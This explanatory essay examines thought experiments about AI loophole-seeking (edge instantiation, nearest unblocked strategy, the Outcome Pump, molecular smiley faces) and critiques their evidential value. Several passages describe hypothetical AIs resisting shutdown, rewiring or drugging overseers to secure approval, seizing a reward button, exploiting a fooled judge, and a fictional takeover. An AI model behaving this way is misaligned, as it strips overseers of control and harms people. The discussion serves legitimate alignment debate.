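# Thought experiments and toy maximizers as evidence that AI systems will seek loopholes

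## Edge instantiation and the imagined cases used to argue for it

Some researchers expect powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems to have a problem called edge instantiation, in which the highest-scoring way to meet a stated goal tends to be an extreme case that the person who set the goal would reject. The term is used in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Its fullest statement is *Edge instantiation*, a page on Arbital, an online reference work whose alignment articles were largely written by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Much of the case for the claim consists of imagined situations, some as old as Greek myth, and very simple mathematical agents. People disagree about how much these examples can establish about the systems that engineers build.

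### Goals, scores and maximizers

In ordinary speech, a goal is a state of affairs that someone wants. A computer needs something it can calculate, so designers supply a score, which is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for better. The score rarely covers everything the designers care about. For example, a school that wants educated pupils may count exam marks because it cannot count education. A proxy objective is the measurable goal that a system receives in place of what its designers want. Loophole-seeking is scoring well on a stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose, as when pupils memorize a leaked answer sheet.

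Most actions have uncertain results, so the theory needs a way to score a gamble. Economists call the score of an outcome its utility. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, explains the arithmetic while arguing against its use in AI policy. An outcome with utility U and a 10% chance of happening counts as 0.1 × U. Adding up these products over all the possible outcomes of an action gives the action's expected utility:

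EU(action) = Σ P(outcome, given the action) × U(outcome)

A maximizer, also called an argmax agent, is an idealized agent that always picks the option with the highest score. If the score is expected utility, it prefers a 10% chance of 50 points, and otherwise nothing, to a certain 4 points, because the gamble has an expected utility of 5. It doesn't settle for a good enough option when another scores higher, even by a thousandth of a point, and it ignores anything the score leaves out.

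### The smiling faces

Arbital's first example of edge instantiation began as a serious proposal. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted an alternative to controlling intelligent machines with laws like those Isaac Asimov wrote for fictional robots. Hibbard (2001) argued in *Super-intelligent Machines* that laws are ambiguous, and he disliked the prospect of "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He proposed that simple machines instead learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned into more powerful machines as their basic values, so that human happiness reinforced whatever behaviour had produced it. In the same column, Hibbard warned against reducing the machine's values to a single number such as average human happiness, which might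 reward behaviour that caused the deaths of unhappy people.

Yudkowsky replied that a machine could satisfy such values without making anyone happy. *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003) quotes a May 2003 message in which he imagined the result as "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". By 2006, in a draft book chapter, he was describing a galaxy tiled with molecular smiley faces instead.

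In this argument, the machine's score rises with the number of things its recognizer counts as smiles. The recognizer learned from examples of people, and those examples don't determine whether it will count a face the size of a molecule. If it does, such faces are by far the easiest smiles to make, and a machine with enough control over matter will make as many as it can. Until the machine has that control, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so people can't tell from its early behaviour what it will do later.

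Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, objected that the smiley-face story contradicts itself by assuming a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human one. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, an email to several mailing lists, answered that the machine is its code, not a separate reader who can inspect the code and hand it back if it does the wrong thing. The machine's choice looks foolish only compared with the outcome its programmers had in mind.

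Two years later, Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* made the point more exact by separating two abilities that Hibbard's objection had treated as one: telling two objects apart, and deciding which of them belongs in the category "smile". The first is easy, but the training examples may leave the second open. Suppose the examples consist of three smiles, marked positive, and various frowns, cats, boats and cars, marked negative. One rule that fits all the examples excludes molecular smiley faces, and another that fits them equally well includes them. However intelligent a system is, it can distinguish a molecule from a person and still have learned the second rule.

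This refutes the charge of contradiction, but it does not show that a system trained on human faces would learn the second rule. That depends on how the system generalizes from its training examples, as Yudkowsky acknowledged. The thought experiment contains no information about how it would generalize.

Yudkowsky also argued that even if the recognizer counted exactly those human expressions that Hibbard would call smiles, a sufficiently powerful machine would do best by fixing a human face in a permanent smile and copying it. Hibbard eventually accepted something close to this. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he wrote that his 2001 proposal might cause AI agents to alter humans to increase their expressions of happiness. He proposed rating predicted futures by the values people hold now, so that the machine would gain nothing by changing people later. He made this concession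 about altered humans, but not about molecular faces.

### A pull towards extremes, beyond ambiguity

Arbital rejects the view that "smile" is just an ambiguous word and that Hibbard should have chosen a clearer one.

If a thousand designs for a smiling object all satisfy the stated goal, and the designers would accept 999 of them, a machine that picked a design at random would choose the unacceptable one about once in a thousand tries. A maximizer ranks the designs by how many smiles each yields from a given stock of material. If the unacceptable design needs the least material, the maximizer picks it every time. The bad design is available because the goal is ambiguous, but it is chosen because it ranks highest.

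A maximizer that has a stock of matter M and uses an amount m for each smile can make M/m smiles. This number is largest when m is as small as the recognizer will accept, so the maximizer makes each smile that small, even though the instructions didn't mention size.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) described this in general terms in *Of myths and moonshine*, a short comment for the website Edge. When a system optimizes a function of n variables but the objective depends on only k of them, he wrote, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. Arbital gives the example of a system that optimizes only for human safety and drives human freedom to zero.

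The word "often" is needed here because a maximizer has no reason to favour any colour if faces of every colour take equal resources to make and score the same. It has a reason to sacrifice something people value when that thing competes with the score, usually for the same resources.

Arbital lists two further assumptions. The first is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a highly capable system can have almost any goal, so intelligence alone does not lead it to care what people meant. The second is that human values are complex. If they were simple enough to write down in full, the highest-scoring outcome would be the one people wanted, however extreme it looked.

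### Forbidding the bad solution

The natural fix, banning the molecular faces and leaving the rest of the goal alone, may fail. According to Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, forbidding one bad solution leads an optimizer to the most similar solution that is not forbidden.

The original score is U₁, and its best attainable outcome, X₁, is the molecular faces. The programmers subtract a penalty P₁ for microscopic faces, giving a new score, U₂ = U₁ − P₁. Whatever made X₁ score well is still in U₂, so the new best outcome, X₂, is likely to be something just outside the ban, such as mannequins slightly too large to count as microscopic. If they then ban all artificial faces, the best outcome becomes real faces wired into a smile. In Arbital's version, a patched system may behave well until it becomes capable enough to find an option that the ban does not cover.

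In 2004 Hibbard revised his proposal so that the machine would continually retrain its recognition of happiness using the agreement of living people. Yudkowsky replied that the machine would then mass-produce whatever its recognizer classed as people expressing agreement.

Arbital attaches three conditions to the claim:

- The system must choose actions by their consequences, or run some similar search, so that whatever recommended X also recommends its neighbours.
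- The domain must be too rich for anyone to list those neighbours. In noughts and crosses a ban on the centre square works, because a person can check all nine squares.
- The system must lack an exact statement of what people value in that domain. A chess program has an exact definition of winning, so its programmers do not face an endless series of patches to that definition.

The Arbital page cites businesses and other economic actors as real-life evidence. When a government outlaws a profitable scheme, these actors very often move to a close variant that barely complies. The page acknowledges that law-abiding humans are a poor analogy for algorithms.

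A commenter on the page, addressed as Paul in the reply, accepted most of this reasoning but argued that sensible engineers will build something else, because a design that maximizes an explicit goal minus a list of penalties "looks totally doomed". According to the reply, the disagreement was about whether advanced systems will "take the maximum of anything over a rich space" at all.

### The other standard cases

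The smiling faces are one of a few examples that recur throughout this literature. King Midas, in the Greek myth, asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and his food turns to gold too. The Sorcerer's Apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot stop it; in Arbital's retelling, an artificial agent told to fill a cauldron floods the workplace. Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) introduced the Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. It gets a woman out of a burning building by blowing the building up. The paperclip maximizer, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, turns everything within reach into them, including people. Russell's coffee robot resists being switched off because it cannot fetch the coffee if it is off.

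Of these cases, only those in which something ranks outcomes and picks the top one bear directly on edge instantiation. Midas's wish is granted literally, and nothing in the myth searches for a highest score. The coffee robot goes wrong in how it pursues its goal, by keeping itself switched on, but the coffee it delivers may be ordinary.

### Five kinds of support

The cases also differ in the kind of support they can give. The Midas story is a parable. It makes a danger easy to remember, but its author chose the ending.

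A thought experiment is an imagined case used to support or test a claim. The writer sets out conditions and works out what would follow from them, so a reader can dispute a particular step, as Hibbard did. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition, according to *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026), and in the 1990s they widely disputed whether thought experiments can create knowledge.

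A toy model is a very simple, highly idealized model of a real phenomenon, and its conclusions come from calculation rather than the reader's judgement. The formula M/m above is a toy model of smile production. A theorem goes further because it holds for everything that fits its definitions. Hibbard, for instance, proved that a certain agent which learns a model of the world, and takes no other action, will report that model accurately. The proof depends on the agent's data coming before its report, so that the report cannot change the data. It does not apply to an agent that acts on the world.

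Finally there is observation, a record of what some real system did.

Writers easily slip from one kind to another, as Yudkowsky did in the smiling-faces exchange. He supported his argument with a story in which the US Army trained a neural network (a program that learns from examples) to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead, because all the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days. In the 2006 email, Yudkowsky referred to "the particular neural network the army was using", treating the story as a real event. By 2008 he was calling it a parable that "might or might not be fact", having come across several versions without ever finding the original source. The story clearly explains how a system can fit its examples and learn the wrong distinction, but it has no value as an observation until someone finds a record of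 the event.

### The dispute

Critics argue that such cases reveal little about the systems engineers build. Ben Garfinkel thinks that most classic arguments for an AI catastrophe by accident rely on "fuzzy, abstract concepts" and "toy thought experiments", according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. Narayanan and Kapoor call the paperclip scenario a speculative risk because the argument for it rests on assumptions that may or may not hold for real systems and that research could help check.

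Defenders answer that an imagined case or a toy maximizer can prove that a failure is possible and show how it would happen. They add that good behaviour in present systems is weak reassurance, since a system may behave well only because it cannot yet take the extreme options.

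## The genie and the Outcome Pump as arguments

In most stories about genies, a wish goes wrong because the genie is malicious or stupid. The Outcome Pump, the imaginary device in Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, has no mind, so it can't be either. If a wish still goes wrong, the fault must lie in the wish or in the way the device selects outcomes, and much of the argument over the story is about which.

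### The burning building

The Outcome Pump contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. A user who connects it to a coin and asks for heads will see the coin land heads. The device works within the laws of physics, and if the user asks for something too unlikely, the time machine breaks down before the outcome occurs.

The user can also give each outcome its own probability of a reset. In Yudkowsky's example, a coin toss is reset 99% of the time if it lands heads and 1% of the time if it lands tails. Heads therefore survives 1% of the time and tails 99%, so even odds become 99 to 1 in favour of tails. To get as much money as possible from a machine that pays out random sums, a user would set lower reset probabilities for larger sums.

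In the story, you use a wheelchair, your elderly mother is inside a burning building, and nobody is near enough to hear you shout. The device doesn't accept English, but it has scanners that can match a photograph. You hold up a picture of your mother, select her whole body, and set the device to increase her distance from the building's centre. The farther away she is, the less likely a reset becomes. You press Enter, and the gas main under the building explodes. The blast hurls her shattered body into the air and rapidly away from the centre.

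The device has an Emergency Regret Button for such cases. Every wish assigns a reset probability of nearly 1 to any future in which the user presses the button, which is meant to make the device avoid outcomes the user would regret. But as the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and kills them. This outcome also avoids a reset, because the device doesn't distinguish between a user who doesn't want to press the button and one who can't.

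Yudkowsky then imagines a patch that rules out any outcome where the building's materials spread over too large a volume. This time your mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

Yudkowsky draws a much wider conclusion from these two failures: "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." You want your mother alive, but you also want her unburnt and not terrified. You would accept the death of the family dog if it died fetching help, though you would rather it lived. You might even have to decide whether her life is worth every surviving copy of a Bach fugue. Listing all the exceptions would mean recording a judgement on every possible course of events. He concludes that a safe genie would have to share all your standards, in which case you wouldn't need to make a wish.

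### The story as a list of premises

The philosopher of science John Norton argues in *Why Thought Experiments do not Transcend Empiricism* that thought experiments are ordinary arguments in vivid form. Pure thought can't produce new facts about nature, so a thought experiment can only transform what people already know or assume. Its result is only as credible as the argument behind it. Norton was writing about the natural sciences, but he expected his analysis to apply elsewhere.

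An example from Norton's *On Thought Experiments* (2004) shows how writing an argument out can expose a false assumption. Someone cuts a long rod from a metal plate, leaving a slot of the same size, and sends the rod drifting at an angle towards the slot. According to special relativity, moving objects contract along their direction of motion. Viewed from the plate, the rod is moving, so it is shorter than the slot and passes through. Viewed from the rod, the slot is moving, so the slot is shorter and the rod can't pass. These results contradict each other, and a reader may conclude that moving objects don't really contract. When Norton set the reasoning out in numbered steps, he found that readers assume, without noticing, that the rod and the slot are parallel from both viewpoints. Viewed from the rod, they actually lie at an angle to each other, and the rod gets through.

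The same treatment of the Outcome Pump gives something like this:

1. The device changes the probabilities of outcomes according to a score. Nothing else affects the result except how likely each outcome was at the start.
2. The user's score is the mother's distance from the building's centre.
3. Some possible outcome that the user would hate puts her farther away than any rescue would.
4. The score favours that outcome strongly enough to make up for its being less likely than a rescue.
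5. Therefore the device will probably bring about an outcome that the user would hate.
6. Whatever exceptions the user adds, some other hateful outcome will satisfy premises 3 and 4, unless the score covers everything the user values.
7. Therefore no wish is safe unless it covers everything the user values.

Yudkowsky stipulates the first two premises, so no reader can dispute them within the story. But anyone who applies the conclusion to a real system has to show that the premises are true of that system.

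Premise 3, that some hateful outcome takes her farther than any rescue, depends on when the device measures the distance. A fire crew might set her down across the street, whereas a blast would throw her much farther. But an hour later, an ambulance might have taken her to a hospital 5 km away, much farther than the blast would have thrown her. Yudkowsky mentions more extreme possibilities, such as a nuclear explosion or a force that flings her out of the Solar System. The premise is probably true if the device can produce outcomes like these.

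The story gives much less support to premise 6, that every list of exceptions leaves a gap, because it tries only one patch. Yudkowsky's main argument for the premise is that events can unfold in too many ways for anyone to list, just as nobody could program a chess computer by specifying a move for every position. One early commenter replied that the preferences hardest to work out are often the ones that matter least. A genie might not know whether someone would prefer a 200-year life with a 20% chance of a painful death or a 201-year life with a 21% chance, but that person would hardly mind if it guessed wrong. It could easily work out that nobody who asks for a long life wants to become a fungal colony. If the commenter is right, a wish might leave out a good deal of morality and still be safe enough to make. The wish in the story would still be unsafe, because it leaves out whether the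 mother survives.

Premise 4 corresponds to Norton's parallel rod and slot. The story never states that the preference for distance is strong enough to outweigh the odds against an explosion, but a reader who accepts the explosion has already assumed it.

### Varying the story

The philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term "intuition pump" in a 1980 reply to John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a program. Searle concluded that running a program can't amount to understanding. In Brockman's *Intuition Pumps* (1996), Dennett called intuition pumps stories rather than arguments. This appears to contradict Norton, but their methods are compatible, because Norton's lists the premises and Dennett's helps to find out which of them produces the reader's verdict.

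*The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping* collects Dennett's remarks on a method for testing thought experiments, which he took from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Dennett says readers should "turn all the knobs", varying the details of the story to see whether the intuition survives. He and Hofstadter found at least five such knobs in Searle's Chinese Room, including the size of the system and the speed at which it works. When Hofstadter misquoted Searle's "bits of paper" as "a few slips", Searle protested that the change misrepresented the argument. Dennett answered that if so slight a change could determine whether a thought experiment works, readers ought to know about it.

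The Outcome Pump is unusually easy to vary, because its rule is a formula. If P is the probability of an outcome without the device, and w is a weight proportional to the chance that the device lets the outcome stand, then

new probability of an outcome = (P × w) ÷ (the sum of P × w over all outcomes)

The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose there are three ways in which the mother might end up outside, and that otherwise she stays in the building:

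- A fire crew carries her out and sets her down 20 m from the centre (1 chance in 100).
- She falls from a window and lands 5 m from the centre (1 in 1,000).
- A blast throws her 200 m (1 in 1,000,000).

If the device requires only that she be outside, it gives all three outcomes the same weight. Their probabilities add up to 0.011001. The crew accounts for 0.01 of that, or about 91%, the fall for 9%, and the blast for about 1 case in 11,000.

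Now suppose the device also weights each outcome by 10^(distance/20 m), so that every extra 20 m makes an outcome ten times as likely to stand. Multiplying each outcome's probability by its weight gives 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 for the crew, 0.001 × 1.8 ≈ 0.0018 for the fall, and 10^-6 × 10^10 = 10,000 for the blast. The blast now accounts for 99.999% of outcomes.

The table shows these two results and four further variations.

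| Setting (invented numbers) | Crew | Fall | Blast |
|---|---|---|---|
| She must be outside; distance doesn't count | 90.9% | 9.1% | 0.009% |
| Outside, and ten times likelier per 100 m | 92.8% | 6.6% | 0.6% |
| Outside, and ten times likelier per 20 m | 0.001% | 0.00002% | 99.999% |
| Ten times likelier per 20 m, but the blast starts at 1 in a trillion | 89.5% | 1.6% | 8.9% |
| Ten times likelier per 20 m, with no credit beyond 20 m | 98.2% | 1.7% | 0.01% |
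| Distance doesn't count, but the crew starts at 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% | 98.9% | 0.1% |

The wish "the farther, the better" nearly always produces the rescue if the weight rises tenfold per 100 m, and the explosion if it rises tenfold per 20 m. The two outcomes are equally likely at a tenfold rise per 45 m. The wording is the same in each case, so the result also depends on selection pressure, meaning how strongly the device favours a higher score, and on how likely each outcome was at the start. The device can save the mother even with a score that ignores her survival, if she would survive most of the ordinary ways of leaving a burning building.

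Even the gentlest setting isn't safe in Yudkowsky's sense, since about one use in eleven ends with a fall. But without the device, she has only about a 1% chance of rescue. Another early commenter hoped to be brave enough to use the pump in the same emergency if there were no other way to help.

The variations also show that scoring by distance affects the story's two disasters differently. It favors the blast, which throws her an extreme distance, but counts against the fall, which leaves her closer to the building than a rescue would. If the weight rises tenfold per 20 m, the rescue has 5.6 times the weight of the fall. The fall can then become the more likely outcome only if it was more than 5.6 times as likely before weighting, perhaps because no fire crew was near. The fall is therefore a poor illustration of the nearest unblocked strategy. A better example would have been a slightly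 smaller explosion that kept the rubble just within the permitted volume.

Yudkowsky's rule about breakdowns adds another variable, the device's failure rate. To reach the blast in these examples, the device would in effect have to reset time about a million times. If it broke down once in every 10,000 resets, it would probably fail before reaching the blast and leave the mother's fate to ordinary chance.

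Commenters on the essay have disagreed about what the starting probabilities would be. One argued that the device only picks among things that might have happened anyway, and that future AI systems will be unsafe only if they optimize too hard. Another replied that the probabilities come from physics, not from anyone's expectations. A small change in the right place might set off an explosion, whereas getting a fire engine there earlier might require many changes at once. A third answered that in that case the smallest change might be a fault in the device's sensors, or a few altered neurons that make the mother jump. This commenter added that if someone builds a machine that samples from such a strange distribution, the wish is no longer really the problem.

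Dennett's rule of thumb was that a thought experiment becomes less useful the further it departs from reality, and the Outcome Pump departs far from it by relying on a time machine. This barely affects the arithmetic, because any process that reweights outcomes by a score follows the same formula. But the numbers put into the formula are less reliable, because no one can measure the starting probabilities or selection pressure of a device that can't exist. Williams and Barwich (2025), in *Science as Intuition Pump*, argue that on Dennett's view people should test and revise their intuitions against scientific findings. For the Outcome Pump, that means finding out how strongly a particular real system selects among outcomes. Engineers can also deliberately limit how strongly it selects.

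### Understanding a wish and caring about it

Unlike the pump, a powerful AI might understand exactly what its user meant. Richard Loosemore, a researcher at Wells College, argued in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) that this makes the usual disaster stories incoherent. The title refers to a scenario in which an all-powerful computer, programmed to maximize human pleasure, puts everyone on a dopamine drip.

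Loosemore imagines the programmers telling the machine that its reasoning can go wrong, and that the drip plan is a perfect example of a design error. The scenario makes sense only if the machine replies, "I don't care." But a superintelligent machine would know that its abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, that its probabilities contain errors, and that it has to cut its searches short for lack of resources. If it still treated its conclusion about human happiness as beyond question, Loosemore argues, it would contain a glaring contradiction. He calls the assumption that it would behave this way the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility.

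He traces the doctrine to one type of design, in which a machine reasons with explicit statements and maximizes expected utility. He prefers a design in which many weak constraints act at once, so that no single badly written goal can dominate. He noted in 2014 that the only existing general intelligences, about seven billion people, were of the second type.

Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had answered an earlier version of the objection in a 2013 essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. He distinguished what a system can work out from what its choices depend on. Programmers must write the machine's goal before they fully understand human values. Bensinger wrote that their imperfect understanding "remains the causal basis" of the machine's actions even after the machine understands human values fully, in a passage quoted in Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating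 the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). Telling the machine to adopt better values once it is clever enough doesn't solve the problem, because the programmers would have to define "better values" in code too.

Barnett also quotes a human parallel from MIRI's technical agenda. People have learned that natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for the sake of reproduction, but this hasn't convinced them that contraception is abhorrent.

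Bensinger's distinction answers the charge of contradiction for a machine that follows the rule "choose whatever scores highest on this function." If the machine knows it makes mistakes, it has reason to doubt claims such as "this plan will make people happy." But the rule can't be true or false, so the machine can doubt every belief it has about the world without acquiring any reason to change the rule. Loosemore predicts that it would redesign itself to be safer, but it would do so only if redesigning itself scored well.

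His objection is much stronger against a machine whose goal contains the concept "what the programmers meant" and that interprets this concept with the same intelligence it uses for everything else. Such a machine would count the programmers' protest as evidence that it had the goal wrong. The disagreement is therefore about whether the machine is designed so that its understanding of people affects its choice of actions or only its predictions.

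The two sides also disagree about whether a safety check would help. Loosemore suggested that part of the program could compare the machine's plans with what the programmers said they intended. Yudkowsky had objected that a machine built to maximize the programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains, and Loosemore asked why a machine that must consult them first would operate without asking. Whether the check would prevent the operation depends on how it works. If approval adds to the score, the machine can get more of it by rewiring the programmers, but a machine that can't act without approval can't operate on them to get it. The falling beam defeats the Regret Button because the button works through the score.

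The Outcome Pump shows that a wish can go badly wrong without being misunderstood, since the pump understands nothing. A bad result therefore needn't mean that the system was stupid. But because Yudkowsky gave the pump no understanding, the story can't show how understanding and choice would be connected in a machine that had both. In particular, it can't show that a system that understood the wish would ignore what it understood.

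Bensinger's answer also assumes that programmers must fix the goal before the machine understands people. The essay *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that AI developers now begin by training their systems on a vast amount of human writing. Very early on, such systems need to know what "helpful" and "honest" mean. The essay grants that a system could know what these words mean without being motivated by them. Still, developers can now use a system's understanding of such concepts while shaping its goals, which Bensinger's programmers could not do.

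### What the story was for

By 2023 chatbots could follow everyday instructions sensibly, and some readers began to cite the Outcome Pump as a failed prediction. They thought Yudkowsky had meant that AI would lack common sense.

Barnett rejected that reading but made a related criticism. He distinguished three things an AI might do: understand human values, give people a usable statement of those values, and care about them. MIRI called the second "value identification", which means producing a function that people can consult to learn whether an outcome is good or bad. Barnett agreed that MIRI's researchers had never thought understanding would be the obstacle, but he argued that they had expected the other two to be hard.

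A system that merely understands values doesn't provide this, because it might lie or stay silent. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant rather than what they literally said. Barnett concluded that value identification was turning out to be easier than MIRI had suggested. He quoted Yudkowsky's passage on how the wish fails to capture a person's judgements, and took it to imply that roughly ordinary human moral judgement would be enough. He left open whether anyone could make an AI care about the resulting function.

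In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of the essay, saying that people were misrepresenting it as proof that he and MIRI had expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding or predicting human values. He wrote that the example "is not about an Artificial Intelligence literally at all". It was meant to illustrate the algorithmic complexity of human values, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that would reproduce all of a person's judgements. That complexity matters to a larger argument about what people would need to get an AI to want.

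The note is right about the device but less convincing about the essay's purpose. One commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky linked to the story in *Lost Purposes*, a November 2007 essay, while describing people who make wishes to "the genie of an imagined AI". An early reader had remarked that the lessons about genies were "supposed to be applied to artificial intelligences". The burning building does little to support the separate claim about complexity. The explosion shows that distance is a bad stand-in for what the user wants, but does not show how long a full description of human values would be. Yudkowsky's case for that length rests on his list of further things the user cares about, from the dog to the fugue.

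In the comments, Yudkowsky told Barnett that even a perfect judge of outcomes would not make human values less complex. He added that nobody could connect such a judge directly to an AI's goals, because the judge would have to take some physical form. If it were a person pressing a button, the AI might drug the person or build a robot to seize the button. Barnett replied that he objected only to how people had used the story, which he regarded as a parable. He thought supervisors could probably stay in control, partly because checking a result tends to be easier than producing one. Another commenter thought that machines could now easily compute very complex functions, including serviceable descriptions of human values, and that the remaining difficulty was making an AI adopt such a function as its own values.

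Suppose a judge, such as a language model, replaces the pump's distance score and rates each outcome from 0 to 100. Again using invented numbers, say the judge gives the rescue 90 points, the fall 5 and the blast 0. There is also a 1-in-a-billion chance of a fault that shows the judge a perfect rescue while the mother burns, and the judge gives that outcome 100.

If the device weights outcomes in proportion to their points, the rescue happens more than 99% of the time. If each extra point makes an outcome ten times as likely to stand, the fault's ten-point lead multiplies its odds against the rescue by ten billion. The fault started out ten million times less likely than the rescue, so it is now about 1,000 times more likely. Barnett's optimism fits the first setting, and Yudkowsky's pessimism fits the second. Which setting is closer to a real system depends on how often its judge can be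 fooled and how hard the system searches for the cases that fool it.

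## Whether vivid stories distort judgement

Most readers of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* will remember the mother's body flying out of the burning building long after they forget how the Outcome Pump works. They may expect AI to find loopholes because they remember that image, not because an argument convinced them. This worry combines three complaints: that imagining an event makes it seem more likely, that the author chooses the ending, and that words such as "wants" and "goal" lead readers to attribute human psychology to a machine.

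### Imagining an event

People often judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) tested whether imagining an event is enough to make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought his victory more likely than the others did. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for the previous college football champions. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but it didn't change their predictions of the team's record.

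Carroll also asked some students to explain the event they had imagined, and this made no further difference. Genie stories explain how their disasters come about, so readers may think the explanation convinced them when picturing the disaster would have been enough.

How easily people imagine something can also affect how they weigh evidence. In *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors in two experiments considered a murder defendant's claim that a DNA match was a coincidence. They seemed to give the claim more weight when they could easily imagine other people who would match. Repetition may also make imagined events seem more plausible. In *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events*, 22 participants gave an average plausibility rating of 2.93 to events they had imagined often and 2.60 to events they had imagined less often.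 Someone who reads about the paperclip maximizer for the tenth time may therefore find it more plausible without having learned anything new.

The higher estimate may still be right. Carter won the election, so the students who imagined his victory had moved closer to the truth. People may also start with estimates that are too low for unprecedented futures, which *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios* (2026) notes are harder to imagine than familiar ones. A vivid story could correct that error or push the estimate too high, and we can't tell which from its vividness.

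### Experts and invented cases

Wording can sway philosophers' judgements even though they work with imagined cases all the time. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In one case, a disease was expected to kill 800 people. Program A would save 200 of them for certain, while Program B had a 1-in-4 chance of saving everyone and otherwise saved nobody. A second version described the same options by the number of deaths, so 600 people would die under Program A. Among philosophers who saw a case of this type first, 32% chose the gamble when the wording mentioned lives saved, and 79% when it mentioned deaths. The figures for the other participants were 43% and 83%.

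The order of the cases also affected participants' judgements. Participants rated two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar: diverting it onto a track where it would kill one person, and pushing someone into its path. When the diversion came first, 24% rated the two actions as morally equal, compared with 45% when it came second. Philosophers were no less affected than other people, even when they claimed expertise on these problems.

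The researchers asked half the participants to consider arguments for and against each action and how they would respond to different versions or descriptions of the case. These participants took up to twice as long to answer, but the effects were no smaller. This counts against Dennett's advice to vary the details of a thought experiment, at least when readers do it in their heads. Varying the numbers in the Outcome Pump is safer because a formula gives each answer.

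Later evidence is slightly more favourable to philosophers. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested five kinds of framing in a preregistered experiment. Only one clearly affected moral philosophers, while two affected laypeople. The additional effect on laypeople came from a case in which a man could save five swimmers by luring a shark towards a fisherman. Their answers depended on whether the question mentioned saving the swimmers or killing the fisherman. The researchers acknowledged that this effect would not remain significant after correcting for multiple tests.

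An unfamiliar setting can also change verdicts. Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014), in *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, moved a trolley problem into a more familiar context, and this reversed an earlier finding about how the role of the person acting affects moral judgement.

Participants in these experiments mainly gave moral verdicts. The genie stories hardly depend on such verdicts, since nobody disputes that blowing up the mother is bad. They depend on readers accepting a prediction about what the device will do, so Carroll's findings are more relevant than the trolley problems. Those findings apply most directly to the story's unstated premise that the preference for distance outweighs the odds against an explosion.

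### The author's choice of ending

Yudkowsky warned about stories shortly before publishing the Outcome Pump. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (October 2007), he complained that people responded to talk of advanced AI by mentioning *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. Unlike a forecaster, who can divide probability among many outcomes, a storyteller has to choose one. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a parody whose hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20%, and a black discus with 45%.

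He also objected that a film gets people discussing a possibility before anyone has found a reason to consider it. Suppose there are 2^100 equally likely possibilities. Ninety-eight bits of evidence would narrow them to four, and two more would leave one, so nearly all the evidence is needed just to reach the shortlist of four. People who begin by asking whether AI will put humans in capsules, as in *The Matrix*, have not gathered the evidence needed to shortlist that possibility.

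A film can distort viewers' judgement even if they don't believe it. According to Yudkowsky, they treat it as "an illustrative historical case". He once made the same mistake. When someone cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel as evidence that brain–computer interfaces would not make people much more intelligent, Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware. He then realized that the character was invented, so there were no real facts about him to dispute. Vinge had chosen to write him that way, perhaps for reasons unrelated to forecasting, and that choice deserved only a little weight as evidence.

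By this standard, anyone who says "look what happened with the Outcome Pump" commits the fallacy. Yudkowsky's story itself is easier to defend, because he states the device's rule before the wish and readers can check whether the ending follows. But the rule allows many endings, depending on the starting probabilities and on how strongly the device selects for distance. The story gives neither, so it has the fault he identified in science fiction of following a single course of events without giving its probability.

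The falling beam looks more contrived but is easier to justify, because the device's rule makes such an accident likely. Once the mother is dead, a user who can press the Regret Button almost certainly will, and the device resets nearly all of those futures. Accidents that stop the user will therefore be common among the futures that remain.

A writer can also reduce the problem by making the claim less specific. "Some outcome the user would hate scores higher than a rescue" covers the explosion and many alternatives, so it is more probable than any one of them, but it is also much easier to forget.

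### The parables of 2025

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, relied more heavily on stories in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Its chapters open with parables, and its middle section follows a fictional AI called Sable as it takes over the world.

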